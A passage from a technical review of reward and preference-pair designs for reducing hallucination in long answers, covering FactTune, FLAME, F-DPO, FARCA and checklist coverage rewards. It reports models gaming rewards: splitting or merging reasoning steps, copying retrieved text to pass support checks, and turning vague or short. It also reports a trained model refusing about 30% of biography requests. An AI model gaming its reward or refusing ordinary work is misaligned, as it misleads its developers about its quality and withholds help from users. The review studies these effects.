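With Llama-3.1-8B, masking raised the share of correct sentences on Gu and colleagues' own test from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because the annotation model that judged the answers had also labelled the training data. On FActScore, masking reached 25.6% and ordinary DPO 23.4%. Gu and colleagues build their preference pairs from factuality alone, taking the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences, so nothing in the training rewards helpfulness or detail.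 On biographies, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4% and incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, even though masking spares true sentences from the penalty.

### From sentences to words

A sentence can mix true and false claims. "In 1905 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics", for example, is wrong only about the year. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) has the model being trained judge whether each of its own statements is true and informative, using a reference document, and converts these judgments into token rewards. BALTO, by Li, Guo and colleagues, penalizes only the words that make a claim false. Each token in those words gets an advantage of −1, and the tokens of true claims split a positive total of the same size as the total penalty. If "1905" is the only wrong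 token and the true claims cover twenty tokens, each of the twenty gets +0.05. BALTO balances the two totals because penalties alone encourage short answers and a fixed bonus for true tokens encourages padding. An answer without errors gets no factual credit, so adding safe claims to it gains nothing.

These methods trust the checker, although checkers often reject true claims. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, estimate how far to trust each verdict. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into claims and finds the tokens behind each one. A verifier scores the claim from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported), then scores it again after the system removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence. If the score r barely moves, the verdict probably did not rest on that evidence. With Δ as the size of the change, the weight and the adjusted advantage are

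$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-0.16}{0.2}\right),\qquad \bar{A}=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

where A is the answer's ordinary GRPO advantage. Take a claim with a score of −0.8 in an answer with an advantage of +1. If removing the evidence changes the score by 0.8, w is 0.96 and the claim's tokens get −0.73, so training discourages them. If the score changes by only 0.05, w is 0.37 and the tokens keep a positive advantage of 0.34.

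This protects true claims that the evidence does not mention, but it protects invented ones equally. Even with a score of −1, a claim of either kind would keep an advantage of about 0.38 in that answer.

FARCA's tests also provide little evidence about long answers. Xie and colleagues scored the reasoning behind short answers and added the factual reward to rewards for format and a correct final answer, with no judge of overall quality. On four hallucination tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 with FARCA, 23.6 with the best earlier factual method and 23.2 with ordinary GRPO. Spreading each verdict over its whole sentence, or trusting every verdict fully, lowered the score by about one point. FARCA's biggest gains were in mathematics, where it scored 63.2% on MATH-500 against 53.2% for GRPO. The mathematics problems in training used ordinary GRPO, so factual credit does not obviously explain this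 gain, and some other difference between the runs may have contributed to all the results.

### What segment scores leave unsolved

Developers who place rewards more precisely still have to decide how much each kind of reward should count. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), for instance, adds a factual score for each sentence to two scores for the whole response, which leaves three weights to choose. In Wu and colleagues' formula, how much relevance counts against factuality also depends on punctuation. The false sentence about Curie's prize earns −0.2. Adding ", with Pierre and Henri Becquerel" creates a second relevant sub-sentence worth 0.3, which raises the reward to +0.1 although the sentence is still false. Splitting the true sentence about polonium and radium into two would double the total reward from 0.8 to 1.6.

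Models trained on rewards for separate reasoning steps have learned such tricks, though Wu and colleagues do not report them in their own model. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models broke simple operations into many steps to raise the share of correct ones, and when the reward was divided by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into one step. A model in *Stop Summation* (2025) wrote a single enormous step because the method of computing advantages penalized solutions with more steps. For long answers, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed ε from the reward for every claim, so a correct claim adds 1 − ε to the total and a wrong one subtracts ε. A claim with probability p of being right then adds p − ε on average, and the model gains from including it only if p exceeds ε. This discourages wild guesses but still rewards claims that are certain but trivial.

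Models can exploit sentence scores by copying, without changing sentence boundaries. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied answers written from retrieved passages, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A copied sentence almost always passes the support check, so even a reward for each supported sentence led models to copy more, write less or write emptier sentences in nearly every test. Their own method rewards only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that say more than the question does. It compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. In the median case, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported ones, but two language-model judges rated the answers only about as good as the original model's.

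Completeness is harder to localize because an omission, such as Curie's second Nobel Prize, has no tokens to penalize. Wu and colleagues attach the completeness reward to the last token, and at λ = 0.95 the effect of an unexpected reward there falls to about 8% fifty tokens earlier. Unless the value model learns to predict the omission in advance, the reward mostly affects the closing words rather than the place where the missing fact belonged.

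## Putting factuality into the preference pairs

DPO uses only which answer in each pair is marked as chosen, so a developer can combine factuality and preference before training by deciding which answer to mark. Training then runs as usual, without a checker or judge.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) ranks answers by factuality alone. Its method, FactTune, samples several answers to each prompt, scores the factual precision of each with FActScore, and forms every possible pair. It labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the chosen one and discards ties. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, so 296 people were enough to produce about 13,000 pairs.

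Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FactTune raised the number of correct facts per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 with Llama-2-7B and cut wrong ones from 5.2 to 2.0. Human checkers also found a gain with the Llama-1 version, from 58% of facts correct to 85%. A variant without Wikipedia turned each claim into a question, asked a model 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This variant reached 84.6% precision on Llama-2 biographies, compared with 89.5% with FActScore.

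The preference pairs did not reward style, and the answers' style changed after training. GPT-4 rated the Llama-1 version's answers less conversational than the fine-tuned model's in 77.5% of 40 cases, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

FactTune's best-known result is an error rate in biographies 58% lower than that of Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained separately on human preferences. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell by a third in biographies, from 25.2% to 16.9%, and by an eighth in medical answers. These smaller reductions are a better guide for a developer who already has a preference-trained model.

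### Separate pairs for facts and for instructions

A year later Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME*, trained on both kinds of preference together. They first ran a pilot study to test which answers should go into the pairs. Llama-2-7B wrote biographies with a precision of 55.4% when it could read retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 39.1% when it couldn't. Training with the retrieval-aided answers as chosen and the unaided ones as rejected produced a model with a precision of only 23.5%. Pairs of unaided answers, ranked by FActScore, gave 41.6%. The researchers attribute the poor result to retrieved passages containing facts the model didn't know, so that training taught it to write details it could not get right by itself.

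FLAME therefore trains on the model's own answers wherever facts matter. A fine-tuned Llama-2-70B first classifies instructions as fact-based if they call for knowledge from Wikipedia, such as a request for a brief history of coffee but not one for a story about a pig on the moon. For fine-tuning, the 1,013 fact-based instructions out of 3,200 are paired with answers sampled from the pretrained model, while the others keep their human-written answers.

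For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of 20,000 more instructions and grades them from 1 to 5 on how well they follow the instruction. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers form an instruction-following pair. If the instruction is fact-based, a checker also measures each answer's precision, and the most and least precise answers form a factuality pair. Lin and colleagues discard the factuality pair if the two answers' instruction grades differ by more than 0.5.

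Suppose the four answers about coffee score as follows:

| Answer | Instruction grade | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.67 | 0.55 |
| B | 4.33 | 0.85 |
| C | 4.00 | 0.70 |
| D | 2.67 | 0.75 |

The instruction pair ranks A above D and the factuality pair ranks B above A, so together they rank B first. If B's grade were 4.00, the gap to A would be 0.67 and the factuality pair would be dropped. Training would then reinforce only A, even though nearly half of its claims are unsupported. Factuality pairs therefore affect only comparisons between answers that are close in helpfulness, and the instruction pairs don't reflect factuality at all.

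The final set had 18,603 instruction pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, and Lin and colleagues sampled uniformly between the two kinds. If that means each kind made up half of every batch, each factuality pair was sampled more than four times as often as each instruction pair. The mixing ratio then acts like the weights in a weighted sum.

The table gives the published results for Llama-2-70B. The win rate compares each model with the one in the second row on AlpacaEval. The other columns give factual precision on biographies, on the fact-based part of AlpacaEval, and on FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge questions.

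| Training | Win rate | Biographies | AlpacaEval, fact-based | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| – then instruction pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| – then factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| – then both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning | 29.1% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| – then instruction pairs | 50.4% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
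| – then both (full FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Training on factuality pairs alone gave a much lower win rate than training on instruction pairs. Training on a mix of both maintained the win rate of instruction pairs and still improved precision on all three tests, although a later attempt to reproduce FLAME did not preserve helpfulness.

Only part of FLAME's gain comes from the factuality pairs. Full FLAME beats standard training by 5.6 points on biographies, and 4.0 of those points come from changing the fine-tuning data. On the other two tests, the pairs account for about two thirds of the gain. Even with them, DPO made the biographies less accurate than they were after fine-tuning. Wrong facts per biography rose from 19.5 to 28.5, while correct facts rose only from 19.9 to 25.9. For little-known people, though, FLAME tended to write less than the standard model and so made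 fewer errors.

Lin and colleagues also tried picking the factuality pairs by a weighted sum, the instruction grade plus five times the precision, which made one grade point worth 20 points of precision. Starting from the model fine-tuned on human answers, this gave a win rate of 50.1% and a biography precision of 45.1%, almost the same as the 51.7% and 44.9% from FLAME's selection rule. Dropping the classifier that identifies which instructions call for facts, and making factuality pairs for every instruction, had a larger effect. The win rate fell to 46.8%, while precision rose by less than two points.

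### Flipping pairs that favour the less factual answer

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026) starts from existing preference pairs. Its method, F-DPO, gives every answer a binary label h, with 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. If the chosen answer has label 1 and the rejected one has label 0, F-DPO swaps them. It leaves all other pairs unchanged.

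This amounts to a strict priority rule. Answer y ranks above answer y′ if

$$h(y)<h(y')\quad\text{or}\quad h(y)=h(y')\ \text{and the original label prefers } y$$

Preference counts only between answers with the same factuality label. A weighted sum can reproduce this order if its penalty is large enough. If the preference score q lies between 0 and 1, and h is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a factual one, the reward q − M·h gives the same ranking for any M above 1, since the best hallucinated answer then scores below the worst factual one. The hard gate also puts factual answers first, but it gives every flawed answer zero, whereas F-DPO still ranks flawed answers by preference. FLAME's filter does almost the reverse, because a large enough gap in helpfulness removes the factual comparison.

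The judge might prefer a lively biography of Marie Curie that wrongly dates her physics prize to 1905 over a plain one without errors. F-DPO flips this pair, making the plain biography the preferred one. If the plain biography also had one wrong date, both would carry label 1 and the lively one would remain preferred.

F-DPO also changes the DPO loss. Let m be the difference between the two log ratios in that loss, which is the amount by which training has raised the chosen answer's log probability relative to the rejected one's. F-DPO subtracts a margin from m:

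$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_r-h_c$$

After flipping, Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use λ = 100. The strength with which a pair pushes on the model is the slope of the loss:

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\lambda\,\Delta h-m)\big)$$

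The paper does not report β. With β = 0.1, the value in FLAME, the weights are:

| m | Ordinary pair (Δh = 0) | Pair with the margin (Δh = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.050 |

At the start of training, the margin only doubles a pair's weight. Its effect is larger later, because an ordinary pair loses almost all its weight by m = 50, while a pair with the margin keeps nearly full weight. Long answers may reach that point soon. If both answers have 250 tokens, an average shift of 0.1 in log probability per token is enough.

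The fading weight also keeps ordinary DPO from moving too far from the starting model. With the margin, the weight hardly fades until m approaches 100, so the low learning rate and the limit of three passes through the data probably did more to limit how far the model moved.

The formula may also explain why the team saw diminishing returns from penalties above 100. With β = 0.1, a pair's starting weight is already 0.099 at λ = 50 and can never exceed 0.100. With β = 0.01, λ = 100 would raise the starting weight by only 46%, so a developer needs to know β before copying a value of λ.

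### Results on seven models

The team, led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, took its pairs from the Skywork preference collection and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer. To get more contrasting pairs, it had a language model insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

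GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that scored below 5. The table compares results on prompts held out from the Skywork data with results on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Model | Held-out: base | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: base | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
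| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

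On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO on all seven, and a lower rate than the base model on all but Gemma-2-2B, where it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Three runs of Llama-3.2-1B with different random seeds gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap for that model.

The results on AlpacaEval are much weaker. The rates were already low, and F-DPO beat the base model in only four of seven cases. Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the held-out prompts, went from about 14 bad answers to about 24 on AlpacaEval. Its 42.4% starting rate on the held-out prompts also looks odd, since the older Qwen2-7B started at 18.2%. Something other than missing knowledge, perhaps the format of its answers, may have lowered its initial grades.

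Weak transfer is a wider problem for this kind of training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues compared models tuned with several preference-learning algorithms and found little or no gain in factuality on datasets unlike the training data.

Helpfulness also rose for all seven models on the held-out prompts, with Qwen3-8B going from 5.92 to 7.07 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO scored about the same as ordinary DPO or better on most models, but Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 with ordinary DPO to 8.00, and its share of inadequate answers rose from 3% to 6%. The team suggests that the method sometimes suppresses well-written but factually uncertain answers.

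In ablations on Qwen2.5-14B, flipping and the margin each lowered the hallucination rate. The rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both. On Gemma-2-9B, however, flipping alone did slightly better than the full method, at 6.4% against 6.8%. Training Qwen2.5-14B on a quarter of the data brought its rate down to 5.0%, and training it on half brought the rate to 1.2%.

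The team also tried removing the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated. It concludes that keeping them works better, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% without them. But two of the five models tested, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, did better without those pairs. Qwen2-7B's rate fell from 8.2% to 6.2%. It is therefore unclear whether training on a preference between two hallucinated answers helps.

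### What one label per answer misses

F-DPO gives a biography with one wrong date the same label as one that is entirely invented. If the judge prefers the invented one, F-DPO keeps that order and training reinforces it. FactTune and FLAME would rank the two by precision and put the nearly correct biography first.

The problem grows with length. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right and the labels are perfect. Pairs of answers then fall into these groups:

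| Claims per answer | Both error-free | Only one error-free | Both with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 20 | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| 40 | 2% | 22% | 76% |

Factuality decides only the pairs in the middle column. With 40 claims per answer, ordinary preference decides more than three quarters of the pairs, and in nearly all of those both answers are flawed. The rule gives factuality strict priority, but it seldom applies to long answers, where it is needed most. The team made up for the shortage of contrasting pairs by adding synthetic errors and rebalancing the data. These steps control how many such pairs there are but do not make the labels any finer.

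The labels also measure more than factuality. Under the labelling instructions, GPT-4o-mini must mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. It would probably mark "Marie Curie was a physicist" as hallucinated, even though the statement is true. This rule discourages empty answers, but it also means some flips correct for incompleteness rather than factual errors.

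A similar doubt applies to GPT-4o-mini's grades. In one published example, the user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO went along with the request and scored 1 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declined and scored 9. The judge's main stated reason for the low score was that the request was illegal. Some of the drop in "hallucinations" on the held-out prompts may therefore come from more frequent refusals.

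Using GPT-4o-mini for both jobs makes such quirks hard to detect. If it wrongly dates Curie's prize to 1905, it will label the correct biographies as hallucinated, training will steer the model towards 1905, and the evaluation will count that as an improvement. The team did compare GPT-4o-mini's grades with people's on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. It also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using multiple-choice scoring, which needs no judge. The model picked the true answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, against 50.0% before training and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. This is better evidence that F-DPO improved factuality, but it is weak evidence about long answers.

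### Why developers match pairs for length

DPO can learn from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including length. Binary labels create a difference in length because, as with Binary RAR, longer answers fail more often. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, and a biography with 10 claims and one with 20 get different labels, the shorter one is labeled factual 79% of the time, so training on such pairs teaches the model to write less.

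Ranking by precision avoids this bias, because average precision stays at 90% whatever the length. But models are usually more accurate on some facts than others. If a short biography has five claims that are each 95% likely to be right, and a long one adds ten that are each 60% likely to be right, their expected precisions are 95% and 72%, so the short one will usually rank higher.

DPO's loss can make the shortcut easier to learn. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so lowering each token's log probability by 0.01 changes m by 1 for a rejected answer of 100 tokens and by 4 for one of 400. Small changes that make long answers less likely can therefore reduce the loss quickly, even if the model doesn't learn which claims are wrong.

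The usual remedy is to keep only pairs whose answers are about the same length. Length then no longer predicts which answer is chosen, so training has to rely on other differences. Chen and colleagues matched pairs this way to train the DPO model they compared with online training.

FLAME instead mixes pairs that lengthen answers with pairs that shorten them. On biographies, compared with fine-tuning on human answers, instruction pairs made answers 22% longer, factuality pairs made them 5% shorter, and the mixture made them 14% longer. F-DPO's synthetic pairs should be fairly well matched in length without any filtering, since each consists of a correct answer and a corrupted rewrite of it. The two answers also cover the same material, so they differ in little except the errors. However, planted errors may be easier to recognize than the ones a model makes by itself.

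A model can still learn to be vague when the preference pairs are matched for length. "She received a major scientific prize early in the twentieth century" is longer than "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", but it contains fewer details that a checker could reject. To discourage vagueness, a developer would have to match the number of claims as well, or keep a preference signal that rewards specific answers.

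## Five rewards compared on the same models

Most experiments on rules for merging rewards are hard to compare because they also differ in their models, prompts or checkers. *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each under the same five rewards, and keeps the prompts and settings the same. Some of the rewards include a third signal, rubric coverage, which is the share of a question's checklist that an answer includes.

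The same team's earlier paper, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the team wanted a third signal. Rewarding answers in which every claim had support made the answers shorter. Adding a reward for answers that a judge considered more informative than the original model's did not bring the missing claims back. Adding a reward for the number of claims did, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the versions compared. Neither added reward specified which facts an answer should contain.

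### How the checklists work

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each read the question and its reference material and list the points that a useful answer should cover. A further step removes duplicates and merges the two lists into a checklist of at most 25 points. During training, a judge reads the answer with the reference material and checklist. It labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not needing evidence, and marks each checklist point as covered or missing.

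A checklist for "Who was Marie Curie?" might have five points: her discovery of polonium and radium, the 1903 physics prize, the 1911 chemistry prize, her birth in Warsaw and her death in 1934. The biography that dates the physics prize to 1905 and omits the chemistry prize covers the other three points, so its coverage is 0.6. A lenient judge might also accept the misdated prize, which would raise the coverage to 0.8.

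With only two labels, a wrong date scores at worst the same as no date. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark, GAMUT, that scores a contradicted point lower than a missing one:

$$s=\frac{M+\lambda P+\mu C}{M+P+S+|\mu|\,C}$$

Here M, P, S and C are the numbers of points that an answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. The value of λ is between 0 and 1, and μ is negative. If μ is −1, the Curie biography scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, and leaving out the physics prize would raise the score to 0.6. *From Refuse to Richness* penalizes false statements only in its separate support score.

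### The five formulas

Let G be 1 if every sentence that needs evidence has support, and 0 otherwise. C is now rubric coverage, V is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a comparison answer, and D is a score for detail. The five rewards are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support alone | G |
| Support, detail and preference | G + λD + μV |
| Support and coverage | G + C, equally weighted |
| Three-part sum | 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1V |
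| Coverage alone | C |

The second reward adapts Chen and colleagues' weighted sum, replacing precision with the pass-or-fail score G. As in the original sum, the judge does not assess accuracy, which the factual score measures.

Four possible answers about Curie show how the formulas differ. The last column adds a gate, G × C, for comparison. The example assumes the judge prefers the second and third answers. It leaves out the team's penalty for very short answers.

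| Answer | G | C | G + C | Three-part sum | G × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with the wrong prize date | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Same biography, date corrected | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| All five points, plus one unsupported remark | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| True sentences that cover none of the points | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under both the three-part sum and G + C, an answer with an unsupported sentence can tie with a fully supported one but never beat it. In the three-part sum, for example, the flawed answer scores at most 0.5 and the supported one at least 0.5. Unlike the gate, both sums still rank flawed answers by coverage.

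### Results on the four main tests

The team tested the models on four sets of 256 prompts: questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding), LongFact, biographies written with the relevant Wikipedia article, and biographies written without it. The table gives averages over the four tests and two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. "Support" is the share of answers in which every sentence passed.

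| Reward | Support, Qwen | Coverage, Qwen | Support, DeepSeek | Coverage, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.365 |
| Support alone | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| Support, detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Support and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.457 |
| Three-part sum | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.436 |
| Coverage alone | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

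Rewarding support alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage but lowered that share. Both summed rewards that included a coverage term improved on the starting models in both columns.

Which sum did better depended on the model. On Qwen, the three-part sum had small leads, though the choice of test prompts could account for its lead in support. On DeepSeek, the simpler sum of support and coverage did better on both measures. The model trained with it matched the support score of the model trained on support alone and covered twice as much of the checklists.

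Detail and preference were poor substitutes for a checklist. On DeepSeek, adding them to support left coverage at 0.163, lower than with support alone.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with rewarding coverage alone. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with this reward, coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. A judge preferred them to the starting model's answers only 3.1% of the time, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

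### How much of the difference is length

Like Binary RAR's reward, the support score is harder for longer answers to pass. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen's answers averaged 4.6 factual sentences after training on support alone and 28 after training on coverage alone. If sentences pass independently and with equal probability, the n-th root of the support score for answers with n sentences gives a rough pass rate per sentence:

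| Reward | Sentences, Qwen | Support, Qwen | Implied pass rate per sentence, Qwen | Implied pass rate per sentence, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.5 | 0.437 | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Support alone | 4.6 | 0.813 | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Support, detail and preference | 8.9 | 0.707 | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Support and coverage | 13.8 | 0.610 | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Three-part sum | 15.4 | 0.580 | 96.5% | 98.1% |
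| Coverage alone | 28.4 | 0.251 | 95.2% | 96.2% |

By this estimate, rewarding coverage alone made Qwen's individual sentences more reliable than the starting model's, even though far fewer whole answers passed. The estimates for the five trained versions of Qwen are within 1.3 percentage points of one another, so most of the large differences in their support scores on this test could come from answer length.

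The estimate is crude, since errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Ryu and colleagues also give some evidence that coverage rewards harm accuracy itself. On a seven-point scale, a judge rated their coverage-trained models 0.76 points lower for factual correctness than a model trained on coverage and precision together. Still, *From Refuse to Richness* doesn't establish that coverage training makes a typical statement less reliable. A claim-level hallucination rate would measure this more directly.

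### Biographies without a source

When the models wrote biographies from memory, support stayed near zero under almost every reward. Whichever reward Qwen was trained with, at most about two of its 256 answers passed. A strict pass-or-fail score therefore gives GRPO very little to learn from on this task.

This test also distorts Qwen's averages. The starting model scored 0.39 for coverage on these biographies, while every trained version scored below 0.05, including the one rewarded only for coverage. The choice of reward is unlikely to explain the drop, since all five versions share it. DeepSeek's starting model scored only 0.05, so Qwen's 0.39 may reflect a difference in how the team ran or graded the untrained model.

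Without this test, the reward with support alone lowers Qwen's coverage from 0.483 to 0.433, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.459 to 0.334 in the main table. The reward with detail and preference raises coverage to 0.545 instead of lowering it.

DeepSeek's best support score on these biographies, 0.29 with the detail and preference terms, is not very encouraging either. The answers averaged under four factual sentences and covered about 3% of the checklist, so many probably passed because they contained almost no information. In the team's earlier paper, human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of biography requests.

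### Tasks unlike the training data

The order largely reversed on tasks outside the main tests. Coverage alone did best, while support alone and support combined with detail and preference did worst. Only the three-part sum improved on both starting models on these tasks as well as in support on the main tests.

The tasks included creative writing and *CL-bench* (2026), in which a model must use new material it is given, such as a product manual or experimental data, to solve problems. After training with support, detail and preference, DeepSeek's creative-writing win rate fell from 0.031 to 0.008 and its CL-bench score from 0.064 to 0.017. Qwen's scores fell by about half.

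Some caution is warranted with these figures because win rates of 3% and under 1% both represent very few wins. The exact size of the drops is also uncertain because some numbers in the paper's analysis differ from those in its results table.

CL-bench's scoring also magnifies small changes. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that a task has 16.6 criteria on average and that an answer must meet all of them to count. In the benchmark's original tests, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of tasks. If the criteria were independent, a fall from about 85% to 78% in the chance of meeting each one would cut the score from 0.064 to 0.017. A model that leaves out a few more details can therefore appear to have lost most of its ability.

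### Does a soft sum beat a gate?

*From Refuse to Richness* argues that the best balance comes from a soft sum without an all-or-nothing gate. The sum gives partial credit to flawed answers, which a gate does not, so training pushes the model less toward short or evasive answers.

The experiment doesn't test this directly. The paper's introduction says that multiplicatively gated rewards did worse, but its results table doesn't include one. Support alone is a strict reward, but it doesn't reward coverage, so the poor coverage it produced is not evidence against G × C.

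The formulas do suggest when a sum might help. Suppose an answer has probability s of being fully supported, and the model considers a new sentence that would cover one more point on a 20-point checklist. The sentence has probability q of having support, and the judge counts the point as covered either way. If the preference score stays the same, the expected three-part reward changes by

$$\frac{0.4}{20}-0.5\,s\,(1-q)$$

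Under the sum, adding the sentence raises the expected reward if s(1 − q) is below 0.04. When the answer is probably clean, with s = 0.8, q must be above 95%. When it probably contains an error, with s = 0.1, q only has to be above 60%. Under the gate, q must be above 91% in both cases if the answer already covers half the checklist. The sum therefore encourages fuller answers on hard questions, but also more guessing.

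Tests in other settings mostly favour some form of gating. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained two versions of a search assistant for the social platform RedNote from the same starting model, one with a weighted sum and one with a smoothed gate. The gate multiplies the usefulness score by a geometric mean of scores for factual grounding, basic quality and format. The gated version did better on six of seven groups of measures, scoring 0.984 against 0.971 for factuality and 0.910 against 0.860 for usability. These scores came from the same system that supplied the training rewards. The gate is also quite soft. If it used eight scores, one complete failure would cut the reward by 44%, not to zero.

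Ryu and colleagues compared a simple average of precision and coverage with their harmonic mean, which falls towards zero if either score does. The average gave 55.3% precision and 26.2% coverage, while the harmonic mean gave 53.2% and 32.5%. The harmonic mean rewards improvements to the lower score more. With precision at 0.5 and coverage at 0.3, raising coverage by 0.1 adds 0.069 to the harmonic mean, while raising precision by 0.1 adds 0.025. Both changes add 0.05 to the average, so training can leave coverage low if precision is easier to improve.

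Adding up the checklist items themselves can also make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical checklist items raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, advice to call emergency services came only after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if every item in it held, recovered a third of the loss on the physician criteria. Adding conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care, brought the physician-criteria score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

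A harder cut-off made little difference in a study of clinical notes. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a note no reward if its F1 score, which combined precision and coverage, was below 0.6. The final F1 was 0.780 with the cut-off after two passes through the data, and 0.782 without it after three. They conclude that the cut-off speeds up training, but they do not report the score without it after two passes. The starting model already averaged 0.73, so the cut-off may seldom have applied.

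These experiments support giving partial credit to flawed answers, but they don't show that adding scores is better than multiplying them, because multiplying coverage by the share of supported sentences would also give partial credit. It's also unclear whether the support score has to be pass-or-fail. In the team's earlier paper, replacing the pass-or-fail score with the share of supported claims slightly improved claim-level accuracy and made little difference to how many answers passed as a whole.

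### RioRAG's checklist from retrieved pages

RioRAG also rewards answers for including the information they should contain, but it has no separate penalty for false claims. Wang, Ren and colleagues designed it for models that read web pages before they answer (*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A language model extracts short facts relevant to the question, called nuggets, from each page, then merges them all into one checklist. If pages conflict, the checklist can record that studies disagree.

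The reward is the share of nuggets that the answer covers, reduced if the answer is too long:

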